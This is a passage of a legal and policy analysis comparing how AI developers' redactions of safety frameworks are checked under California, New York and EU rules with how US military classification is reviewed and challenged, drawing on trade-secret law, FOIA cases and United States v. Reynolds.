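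The word "necessary" covers one part of the five-part test for a security justification, because redacting a page is not necessary if deleting two sentences would be enough. But the developer does not have to weigh the harm of disclosure against what the public loses from redaction. The California Legislature accounted for marginal risk in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information from a model if people can already find something similar elsewhere. The redaction clause does not repeat this exclusion, though a developer would struggle to show that it needed to hide something already public.

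These rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act. METR's November report on Anthropic was not one of them, so Anthropic's redactions only had to satisfy its agreement with METR.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law. The grounds for redaction, the duty to explain and the five-year rule are now the same in both states.

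As first signed, New York's RAISE Act required large developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removes this important check and gives officials no right to see the unredacted protocols.

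The law does create an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, expressly including rules on sending frameworks to the office. If the office required unredacted frameworks, that would restore most of what the amendments took away.

New York also requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. This difference could matter more than the redaction clause, because a company that writes vaguely has little to redact. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and members of the public cannot sue under the act.

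### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale dangers that come with the models' abilities). Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

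Signatories agree to show regulators far more than they show the public. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a company gives the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The company normally also provides a full report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact the report only if national security law requires it. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the model's architecture, which may be more than METR can see at Anthropic.

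The public gets a summary of the framework and the report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. The code does not require it to mark these removals or give a reason for each. So European officials see more than their American counterparts, but readers of the European documents may learn less about what is missing.

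The code also requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to released models. Signatories cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The code requires a full report only when a model goes on the market, so a model that a company uses only internally may never need one, though California's summaries do cover internal use.

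Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to companies that have not signed the code. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

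Officials must keep what they learn confidential. A critique of the AI Act's confidentiality rules (Article 78) on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that regulators can disclose information only when "strictly necessary", while companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. The complaint that companies can use such claims to keep regulators out applies less to signatories, who have promised to hand over unredacted documents. But if the AI Office found that a company had removed something from its public summary for a bad reason, it might still be unable to tell the public what it was.

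### One redaction under three laws

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that its monitoring software checks 60% of the work its AI agents do inside the company. Before publishing the framework, the developer deletes the figure and cites cybersecurity. The figure might be slightly useful to an intruder, but the developer mainly wants to avoid embarrassment.

| Step | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU, if the developer has signed the code |
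|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the public reason? | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it chooses to give one |
| Who outside the company has a right to see the figure? | Nobody | Nobody, unless the state makes a new rule | The AI Office |
| Who can object formally? | The attorney general | The attorney general | The AI Office |
| What can happen next? | A lawsuit and a penalty of up to $1 million | A lawsuit and a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Private talks, then orders or a fine |

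In California, the attorney general would see only a note that the developer had removed a detail of its monitoring. Without a tip from an employee, whom the law may protect from retaliation, the attorney general would have little reason to suspect this redaction more than any other. If the attorney general sued, the state could demand the original text as evidence, and a judge would decide whether the redaction was necessary.

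In Europe, the AI Office would already know that the monitoring software misses 40% of the agents' work. It could ask why, and require better monitoring if the answer was poor. That might protect the public better than publishing the figure would. But the AI Office would mainly be judging whether the risk was acceptable, and it could let the developer withhold the figure from the public without deciding whether the developer had a good reason to.

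Disputes over actual redactions may also stay private. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office has held these talks since 2025 and planned to intensify them after gaining its new powers.

### Trade secret claims that nobody tests

The developer in the example could also have called the figure a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost any information can qualify if the company actually keeps it secret and it has commercial value because competitors don't know it. This can include model weights, algorithms, knowledge of which methods failed, and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability.

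Hattingh had two objections to how bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois treated trade secrets. One was that the public may need to know a genuine trade secret to understand a risk. A developer might invent an efficient safety test that any competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea. The developer could then lawfully redact the whole test, and readers would have no way to judge the results.

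He also objected that companies could redact information that is only arguably a trade secret. Courts usually rule on such claims only when someone sues, so until then the redaction is presumed valid. A lawyer could argue that the 60% figure is a trade secret because rivals would quote it to customers. The argument is weak, but the developer may never have to defend it.

Hattingh proposed two remedies. The first is a public interest exception that would stop a developer from redacting a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The second is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could then defend itself or suggest another way to inform the public, before publishing a revised version.

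California and New York adopted neither remedy, so both objections apply to the laws they enacted. Hattingh noted that California's bill was the only one of the four that gave officials no access to unredacted text, and New York has since dropped that access too. The attorney general can sue, so developers do not have complete freedom, but a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to find out what one redacted paragraph contains. The EU code gives officials the access Hattingh wanted but gives the public no clear way to contest a removal.

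Hattingh considers the public interest exception the more important remedy because it would also set expectations about how the government will treat AI companies' trade secrets, which could matter in court. The exception would help less with doubtful security justifications because it would apply only to trade secrets. A developer could avoid it by relabelling a redaction "cybersecurity" or "public safety", and many details would fit more than one label, as Anthropic's defence of its November redactions showed. A procedure for contesting redactions would help more with such justifications, provided it covered every ground for redaction and officials had expert help.

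### The case for deferring to developers

There are good reasons to let developers decide first what to redact. They usually know better than a state's lawyers what a rival or an intruder could do with a detail. Officials can also correct a wrongful redaction later, but they can't make a published detail secret again. Each copy that officials hold is also one more that someone could steal. Evidently for this reason, the California Legislature told the Office of Emergency Services to show reports on internal risks only to staff who need them.

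Stricter limits on redaction might also lead companies to write less. A developer that expects a dispute over redacting a paragraph can leave it out of the framework, unless the law clearly requires it. This is the strongest of these arguments, and it suggests that a right to contest redactions would work best alongside detailed rules on what a framework must contain.

These arguments don't justify giving the developer the final decision. If officials lack expertise, they can hire experts. The AI Office, for example, can appoint members of its scientific panel to evaluate a model. Officials can reduce the risk of theft by reading a disputed passage at the company's offices. The risk of irreversible disclosure is a reason to keep a passage secret until the dispute is over. Hattingh's proposal would also leave the first decision to the developer and let the attorney general choose which redactions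 to challenge.

### The constitutional limit

American legislators can't simply order companies to publish their trade secrets, because courts treat trade secrets as property. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and publishing a secret destroys its commercial value. According to Hattingh, a company's challenge would probably depend on whether it had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the information would stay secret.

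The leading case is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, some of it under a legal assurance of confidentiality. Congress later allowed the agency to disclose such data to protect health or the environment. The Supreme Court ruled that disclosing data submitted under the assurance would be a taking, but disclosing data submitted after the law changed would not, because Monsanto then knew the agency might publish it.

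A federal appeals court went further in 2002, when it struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if this could reduce risks to public health. Although nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, the court found that the company could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

Hattingh worries that AI laws will create a similar tradition. The longer states let developers redact any trade secret, the better developers can argue that they invested expecting to be able to do so. He therefore wants legislators to adopt a public interest exception early. A state could also offer compensation, or make disclosure a condition of some benefit, such as protection from certain lawsuits. xAI already invoked the Takings Clause in December 2025, in a lawsuit challenging a different California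 law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

The Takings Clause is a much smaller obstacle to letting officials read redacted text in private, because a secret keeps most of its commercial value if the officials don't pass it on. A state could also safely order a company to publish information that turned out not to be a trade secret. So the procedure for contesting redactions should be the easier of Hattingh's two remedies to defend in court.

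### How officials test secrecy claims about chemicals

Companies in other industries already have to defend their trade secret claims to regulators. Hattingh cites several states' fracking rules and federal rules on hazardous chemicals, which also let members of the public petition for a review.

Under the federal Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, a company can keep the exact identity of a chemical out of its public reports, but it must name the general class the chemical belongs to. It must give the Environmental Protection Agency the true identity and explain why it is a trade secret. It must also show, among other things, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and that rivals could not easily identify the chemical by reverse engineering. The agency can fine a company for a frivolous claim.

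Under similar rules for AI, the developer in the example would have to send a regulator the 60% figure and explain how rivals could profit from it. A journalist who noticed the redaction could ask for a review. The developer's trade secrecy claim would probably fail, and the developer might publish the figure first to avoid an embarrassing ruling.

The chemical rules would not suit AI models perfectly. A chemical's identity is a single fact, and officials can check fairly easily whether it is already public, but a passage about a model's training may contain dozens of facts that are harmless separately but useful together. Officials also use the chemical rules to test claims of commercial harm. To test a security justification, a regulator would need different experts, who could assess who could misuse the information and how much it would add to what those people already have.

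Some states already limit trade secrecy for safety reasons. Hattingh notes that California exempts certain health and safety data from trade secret protection, and Pennsylvania can require companies to disclose safety information about storage tanks even if it is a trade secret.

### What Congress might change

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office, developers could redact details of "risk-prevention mechanisms" in addition to information covered by the usual grounds. That would make it easier to withhold the design of safeguards. But PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, reports that developers would give the federal regulator unredacted copies, which neither California nor New York now requires.

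Very large developers would also need a review by an independent, government-licensed organisation. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a company that defended an unlawful redaction for a month could owe about $30 million.

The bill's effect on state law is still changing. The original version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could then still add a public interest exception or a procedure for contesting redactions, both of which the original might have prevented.

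Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would override state rules on public risk disclosures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Any bill the current Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the Trump administration's main attempts to override state AI laws have come through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, so for now California's redaction rules stand and New York's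 are due to take effect in January.

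## How military secrecy is reviewed

California and New York don't give outsiders a right to read what an AI developer redacts. The US government keeps far more secrets than any developer, but people outside the office that classified a document can often read it and challenge the classification.

In a hypothetical case, the Pentagon tests an AI tool that identifies military vehicles in drone video, and the testers find that in fog it mistakes 12% of civilian trucks for military ones. An enemy who learned this could use ordinary trucks as decoys on foggy days. The figure would also embarrass the officials who bought the tool.

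### Marking the secret

Information is classified when an official formally marks it as damaging to national security if disclosed. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classification. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, issued new procedures under it.

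Only an official with delegated authority can classify information for the first time. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. "Confidential" is for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified.

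Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They may therefore keep the fog figure secret to protect the decoys, but not to avoid embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce because an official with both motives can mention only the decoys.

The official must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If there is no obvious one, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25. The main exceptions to these limits are the identities of human intelligence sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction. The official must mark which parts of the document are secret, so the rest of the test report can stay unclassified.

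These rules cover much of the five-part test for a security justification, including the requirements that the harm can be described and that the withholding is narrow. But they don't normally require the official to weigh the harm against what the public loses. A leak also doesn't end the classification, so a document can stay officially secret after newspapers have printed it.

Most people who mark documents as classified never have to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. They copy the marking from an earlier document or follow a classification guide, which lists the subjects an agency treats as secret. Goitein (2023) reports in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, her Senate testimony for the Brennan Center for Justice, that officials made more than 50,000 new classification decisions in fiscal 2017 and nearly 50 million based on existing documents or guides. If a guide is too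 broad, thousands of people will repeat its mistake.

### Checks inside the executive branch

| Check | Who can start it | Who reads the secret | Can the reader order its release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff challenge | Anyone cleared to hold the document | An impartial official, then the appeals panel | Yes, unless the President overrules the panel |
| Mandatory declassification review | Almost anyone | The agency, then the appeals panel | Yes, unless the President overrules the panel |
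| ISOO inspection | ISOO | ISOO's inspectors | ISOO can require the agency to declassify |
| Inspector general's inquiry | The inspector general | The inspector general's staff | No |
| Congressional oversight | Committees and their investigators | Members and cleared staff | Only through a vote, and rarely |
| Freedom of Information Act lawsuit | Anyone whose request the agency refuses | The judge, if the judge chooses | Yes |

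An engineer who worked on the drone tool could challenge the marking if they thought it was wrong. Under the executive order, staff are encouraged and expected to do this, and retaliation is forbidden. The National Archives' *Classification Challenges* explains that the challenge must be in writing but need only ask why the information is marked at that level.

Few people formally challenge classification decisions. There were 721 challenges in fiscal 2017, or about one for every 70,000 decisions to mark something secret, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2011) reports that most people with clearances did not know they could make a challenge, and that agencies overturned 16% of the challenged decisions in fiscal 2010. In 2015, more than half of challenges succeeded at least in part, according to the watchdog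 group POGO. ISOO left the number of challenges out of its report for fiscal 2018, so it is hard to tell whether the system has improved since.

People without clearances can ask for a mandatory declassification review, which requires an agency to reconsider whether a particular document should stay classified. Some intelligence files and the sitting President's records are exempt. If the agency refuses, or takes more than a year to answer, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel reviews information that originated with the CIA.

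The panel has usually overruled the agencies at least in part. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) shows that, of the 3,168 documents the panel decided on between 1996 and 2019, it released 32% in full and 43% in part, and upheld secrecy for 25%. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows that the panel upheld secrecy for a similar share, 7 of 33 documents, and released 20 in full and 6 in part.

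This is strong evidence that agencies keep secrets too long, because the people overruling them work with secrets professionally. It doesn't show that three quarters of all secrets are unjustified. Requesters choose which documents to contest, many of the documents are decades old, and a release "in part" may disclose little.

The panel is also slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others without a decision and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take 50 years. On 31 August 2026, ISOO announced the release of 38 documents in appeal 2008-026, the newest from 1975. A journalist who asked for the fog figure today might not get it until long after the Pentagon had stopped using the tool.

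ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) blames agencies for much of this. More than half of the appeals are waiting because an agency missed a deadline. The procedures that ISOO (2026) issued in August let the panel send these cases back, which gives an agency that has already missed its one-year deadline another year. This may shorten the panel's queue more than it shortens the requester's wait. A more promising change requires agencies to update their classification guides to reflect each ruling, so one successful appeal can correct many later markings.

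ISOO can inspect agencies without waiting for a complaint. In fiscal 2024 its inspectors visited five agencies, read 161 classified documents and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the 34% figure does not measure how many documents should have been public. The faults in classification guides were more worrying. Eight of the nine guides ISOO examined were deficient, and three either gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader.

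Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, can read classified records but can only recommend changes. The Defense Secretary can cite national security to stop some inquiries by the Pentagon's inspector general, but must tell Congress. A 2010 law required inspectors general to look for overclassification, meaning classifying information whose release would do no damage, or classifying information at too high a level. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found none, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *IC Inspector General Finds No Overclassification*. But Robert Litt, the agencies' senior lawyer, had recently said that the agencies needed to look harder at what they classified. The panel's record lends some support to Litt's view.

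### Congress and its investigators

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and few staff have them. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) reports that each member of the House can have two cleared aides in their own office. Senators normally get two as well. The House aides cannot get access to "sensitive compartmented information", which covers much of what intelligence agencies produce. A member who wants to understand a highly secret AI programme therefore depends on committee staff, whose clearances the committee's chair controls.

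Congress can in principle publish a secret against the President's wishes. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* describes how the House intelligence committee can propose a release and give the President five days to object. If the President objects, the committee can ask the full House to decide. This procedure gives the committee some leverage, but a majority of the House must be willing to take the blame if the release does harm.

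The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates spending and programmes for Congress. Its cleared staff can read classified test results but cannot declassify them. When a report contains secrets, GAO gives Congress the full report and often publishes a version without them. GAO chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions, so the public at least gets an independent summary. However, intelligence agencies have often resisted its inquiries.

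### Freedom of Information Act lawsuits

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal record and sue if the agency refuses. The act exempts properly classified information. In 1973, the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not question an agency's decision to classify a document. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, so that judges could read the documents and decide for themselves whether the agency had classified them properly.

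The agency usually begins by giving the court a Vaughn index, an itemised list named after a 1973 case. For each withheld document or passage, the agency names the exemption it is relying on and explains why it applies. For the fog figure, the agency might describe two lines in a table of results and say that they reveal conditions in which the tool performs badly. The requester could reply that the manufacturer had already published similar results. Even if the two lines were properly secret, the agency would have to release whatever else on the page it could reasonably separate from them.

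If the index does not settle the matter, the judge can read the page privately (in camera), without the requester or their lawyer. But judges often decide without reading it. They give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements about national security, and usually accept a logical or plausible explanation unless something in the record contradicts it. The judge would probably accept the decoy argument, and might never learn that the tool got 12% of trucks wrong or ask whether the agency could have released that figure without mentioning fog.

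An agency can refuse to say whether a record exists if its existence is secret. In 2013, a federal appeals court did not let the CIA do this in a case about drone strikes, because the President and other officials had discussed the strikes in public. The CIA then had to account for its records but did not automatically have to release them.

Requesters have to choose between the courts and the appeals panel, since the panel won't take a case while a lawsuit over the same information is pending. A lawsuit costs more, but it puts the agency under a judge's deadlines.

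### United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew.

The Air Force refused to release the documents. The Secretary of the Air Force formally claimed that they were privileged, and a second official swore that releasing them would seriously hamper national security. The trial judge offered to read them in private to see whether they contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1951), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling.

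The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The majority said that a judge must decide whether the circumstances are appropriate for a claim of military secrecy, and should examine the claim more closely when the other side badly needs the evidence. But if there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading it, even in private. The majority found such a danger because the plane was testing secret equipment. It also noted that the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify. None of the justices had read the report. The widows settled for $170,000.

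In 2000, the daughter of one of the engineers found the report, which the Air Force had since declassified. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original state secrets case papers not fraud court* recounts that the report mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details, and that the secret project had nothing to do with the accident. The report attributed the crash to negligent errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, which was roughly the evidence the widows had needed.

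The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case in 2003, and it declined. They then sued in a lower court, arguing that the Air Force had lied to the justices. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the government replied that a document that looks trivial today may have been sensitive 50 years earlier, and that even perjury by its witnesses would not amount to fraud on the court.

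The families lost again in 2005, when the Third Circuit found no proof of perjury in *Herring v. US*. The court reasoned that the Air Force could truthfully have meant that the report revealed how the B-29 worked, not that it described the secret equipment.

That reading is possible but generous. The Soviet Union had already built its own copy of the B-29, so it probably had little to learn about the aircraft from the report. The court also answered a narrower question than the one the public cares about, because the families had to prove deliberate fraud, and an official can exaggerate a danger sincerely. If the trial judge had spent an hour with the report in 1950, he could have removed the references to the equipment and given the widows the rest.

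Reynolds is still the leading case on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. In 2022, the Supreme Court relied on Reynolds to let the government refuse to confirm whether the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA had run one there.

### Britain's special advocates

A judge who reviews secret evidence without the other side present hears only the government's explanation of it. Since 1997, Britain has tried to solve this problem with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent the interests of someone who may not see the evidence. Parliament introduced them for deportation cases and extended the system to ordinary civil lawsuits in 2013.

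A special advocate can talk freely with the excluded person before reading the secret material, but afterwards normally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. In a closed hearing, the advocate first argues that the government should disclose more, then challenges whatever stays secret by cross-examining witnesses and pointing out gaps.

In Reynolds, such an advocate could have read the report and told the judge that it barely mentioned the equipment. In a dispute over the fog figure, the advocate could suggest publishing the overall error rate and withholding only the details about weather.

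The system's main weakness is that the advocate cannot ask the person who knows the facts. A suspect might have an innocent explanation for a secret photograph, but the advocate can't describe the photograph to find out. In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. In 2011, most special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair and opposed extending them. The limit on communication is less of a problem when the only issue is whether a document is dangerous to publish, because an advocate with the right expert can argue about that without much help from the requester.

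### How much is overclassified

Officials have complained of overclassification since at least 1956, and some have estimated its extent. Goitein cites a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush who estimated that half of classification was excessive, and an official on Reagan's National Security Council who thought only 10% protected legitimate secrets. According to an opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-57*, which cited experts inside and outside government, between 50% and 90% of classified material could safely be public.

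The people who gave these estimates knew the system well, but they were guessing. An audit of documents that agencies had removed from the National Archives' open shelves gives a firmer figure. Auditors judged 24% of the removals they sampled clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006). The public had already been able to read these old records, so the error rate for new military secrets could be quite different.

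Some officials have broken the rule against hiding embarrassment. In 1947, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Other cases are merely silly. The Navy kept a report on shark attacks secret until 1958, though newspapers had covered several of the attacks. In 2006, a diplomat classified a description of a typical wedding in Dagestan.

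Goitein blames incentives more than malice. An official who fails to protect a secret can lose their career, but she says no one has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. The executive order allows the same penalties for both failures, from a reprimand to dismissal. Officials who are unsure whether to classify something therefore have a personal incentive to do so, even though the order requires them not to.

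End dates have not solved the problem either. Classified records of lasting historical value are supposed to become public automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt some and review the rest for each other's secrets before release. The Public Interest Declassification Board complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that the 9/11 Commission's interviews with the President and other officials are still classified, against the commission's wishes. AI may speed up the reviews. By June 2024, the State Department had used it to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables.

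### The case for deference

Judges have good reasons to be cautious about overruling officials. An intelligence officer may know that a document that looks unimportant would fill the last gap in what an enemy knows. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1985, when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on its mind-control programme. A judge who wrongly orders disclosure cannot reverse the mistake, and voters can hold a President, but not a judge, responsible for national security.

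These are strong reasons for a judge to listen carefully to officials, but much weaker reasons not to read the document. Federal judges regularly handle classified evidence in criminal trials under a 1980 law, which lets them approve summaries in place of the original. If a judge finds that the defendant needs a secret and the government still refuses to disclose it, the judge can dismiss the charges. Insisting on secrecy can therefore make the government lose a criminal case, whereas in Reynolds it helped the government win.

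Assessing a secret does not always take an expert. In 1971, the Nixon administration asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The administration's lawyer, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, read the items that officials most wanted to protect and quickly concluded that most posed no serious threat. He defended only a fraction of them in court.

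### Tests of military AI

Several groups inside the government that did not build or buy the tool could see the fog figure, including the armed service's own operational testers, the Pentagon's inspector general, GAO, and members of the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces. A 2023 Pentagon directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so those officials would need the test results.

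That list is shorter if the tool belongs to a special access programme, which limits a secret to named people. An agency head can then restrict ISOO's access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone.

The most important independent reviewer is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983, partly because it doubted that the armed services would judge their own weapons strictly. The director reports to the Defense Secretary and to Congress, and a major weapon normally can't enter full production until the director has reported on how it performed in realistic tests. Software that the Pentagon buys quickly and updates every few weeks fits this system badly, because it may have no single moment when production begins.

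The office's formal powers over AI grew shortly before its staff was cut. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46 people, about half the previous number, and said the change would save more than $300 million a year by removing duplicated work. Some of the work may well have been duplicated, but duplication is useful when a service tests its own weapon, because it provides a second opinion. A smaller office will have to choose which AI systems to leave to the services to test.

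Other checks have weakened too. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. A successor can open the same inquiries but knows that the job is less secure. GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon lacked department-wide guidance on buying AI, which makes it harder for auditors to say what a programme should have tested.

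Officials can also withhold test results without classifying them. In January 2022, the testing office issued its annual report in two versions and included some details only in the one marked "controlled unclassified information". This label covers sensitive material that does not qualify as a national security secret. A journalist can still request the material under the Freedom of Information Act, but cannot take a refusal to the appeals panel, which deals only with classified information.

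More AI test results are likely to become classified. In a June 2026 executive order, the White House told several departments to set up a classified process within 60 days for assessing the advanced cyber abilities of AI, with the National Security Agency among those involved. Anyone who classifies a result from that process must follow the ordinary rules, which include being able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause and setting an end date for the classification. That same month, White House officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments. They did not need to meet those conditions, because an agency can decline to publish unclassified work. But if someone formally requested an assessment, the agency could withhold it only under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which it might have to defend before a judge.

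## How company secrecy differs from military secrecy, and where the two meet

An AI company cannot classify its findings, however dangerous they are. Only the government can classify information, and only if it owns or controls the information or had someone produce it. (The main exception is nuclear weapon design, which the government treats as secret even when a private citizen works it out.) Companies instead rely on locked systems, contracts and the threat of lawsuits.

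| Check | Military secret | AI company's secret | Where the check is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may declare it secret | An official with delegated authority, or staff applying that official's decision | Anyone the company chooses | Military |
| By what standard | Disclosure would do damage that the official can describe | None for most facts; a trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and the company must take reasonable care to protect it | Military |
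| For how long | 10 years by default and normally 25 at most, with exemptions | As long as the company can manage | Military on paper, companies often in practice |
| Who can inspect it | Government inspectors, cleared congressional staff, judges | Evaluators the company invites, some regulators, opponents in a lawsuit, Congress by subpoena | Military |
| Who can overrule the decision | The appeals panel, judges, the President | Judges and legislators, in particular disputes | Military |
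| What happens to someone who withholds too much | A reprimand or dismissal in theory, almost nothing in practice | Fines, court sanctions or shareholder lawsuits, if the secrecy broke a disclosure rule or misled investors | Companies |
| What happens to someone who discloses without permission | Loss of clearance, and up to 10 years in prison for each offence | Usually dismissal or a lawsuit; prison for stealing trade secrets | Companies, because insiders risk less by speaking |

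The military system has stricter rules for making information secret. An official has to fit the information into a legal category and set a date when the secrecy ends, while nobody at an AI company has to write down why a test result is confidential unless a law such as California's covers the document. The military system also has standing inspectors and an appeals panel that has usually overruled agencies at least in part.

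Companies have more trouble keeping secrets than militaries do. Trade secret law lets a rival discover the same thing independently, or take a product apart to see how it works. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so employees can take their know-how to a rival even if they may not take documents. But rivals look for methods they can copy, and they have little reason to look for another company's failed safety test.

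### What lawsuits uncover

A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents it has shown to no evaluator. In American courts, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. A company can't refuse just because the evidence is confidential, but the judge can issue a protective order limiting who reads it, sometimes to the other side's lawyers and approved experts. A developer that calls its training data too sensitive to show anyone therefore has to explain why restricted access would not be enough.

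Even when it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the New York Times depended on OpenAI's computers to search the training data. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspaper's side had requested.

Judges also test companies' reasons for secrecy when the evidence is filed in court. In January 2025, Meta asked a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, to hide parts of documents about its use of pirated books. He refused, finding that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. In one of the passages, an employee warned that press coverage of the pirated books might weaken Meta's position with regulators. No outside evaluator has yet published such blunt criticism of an AI company's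 redactions.

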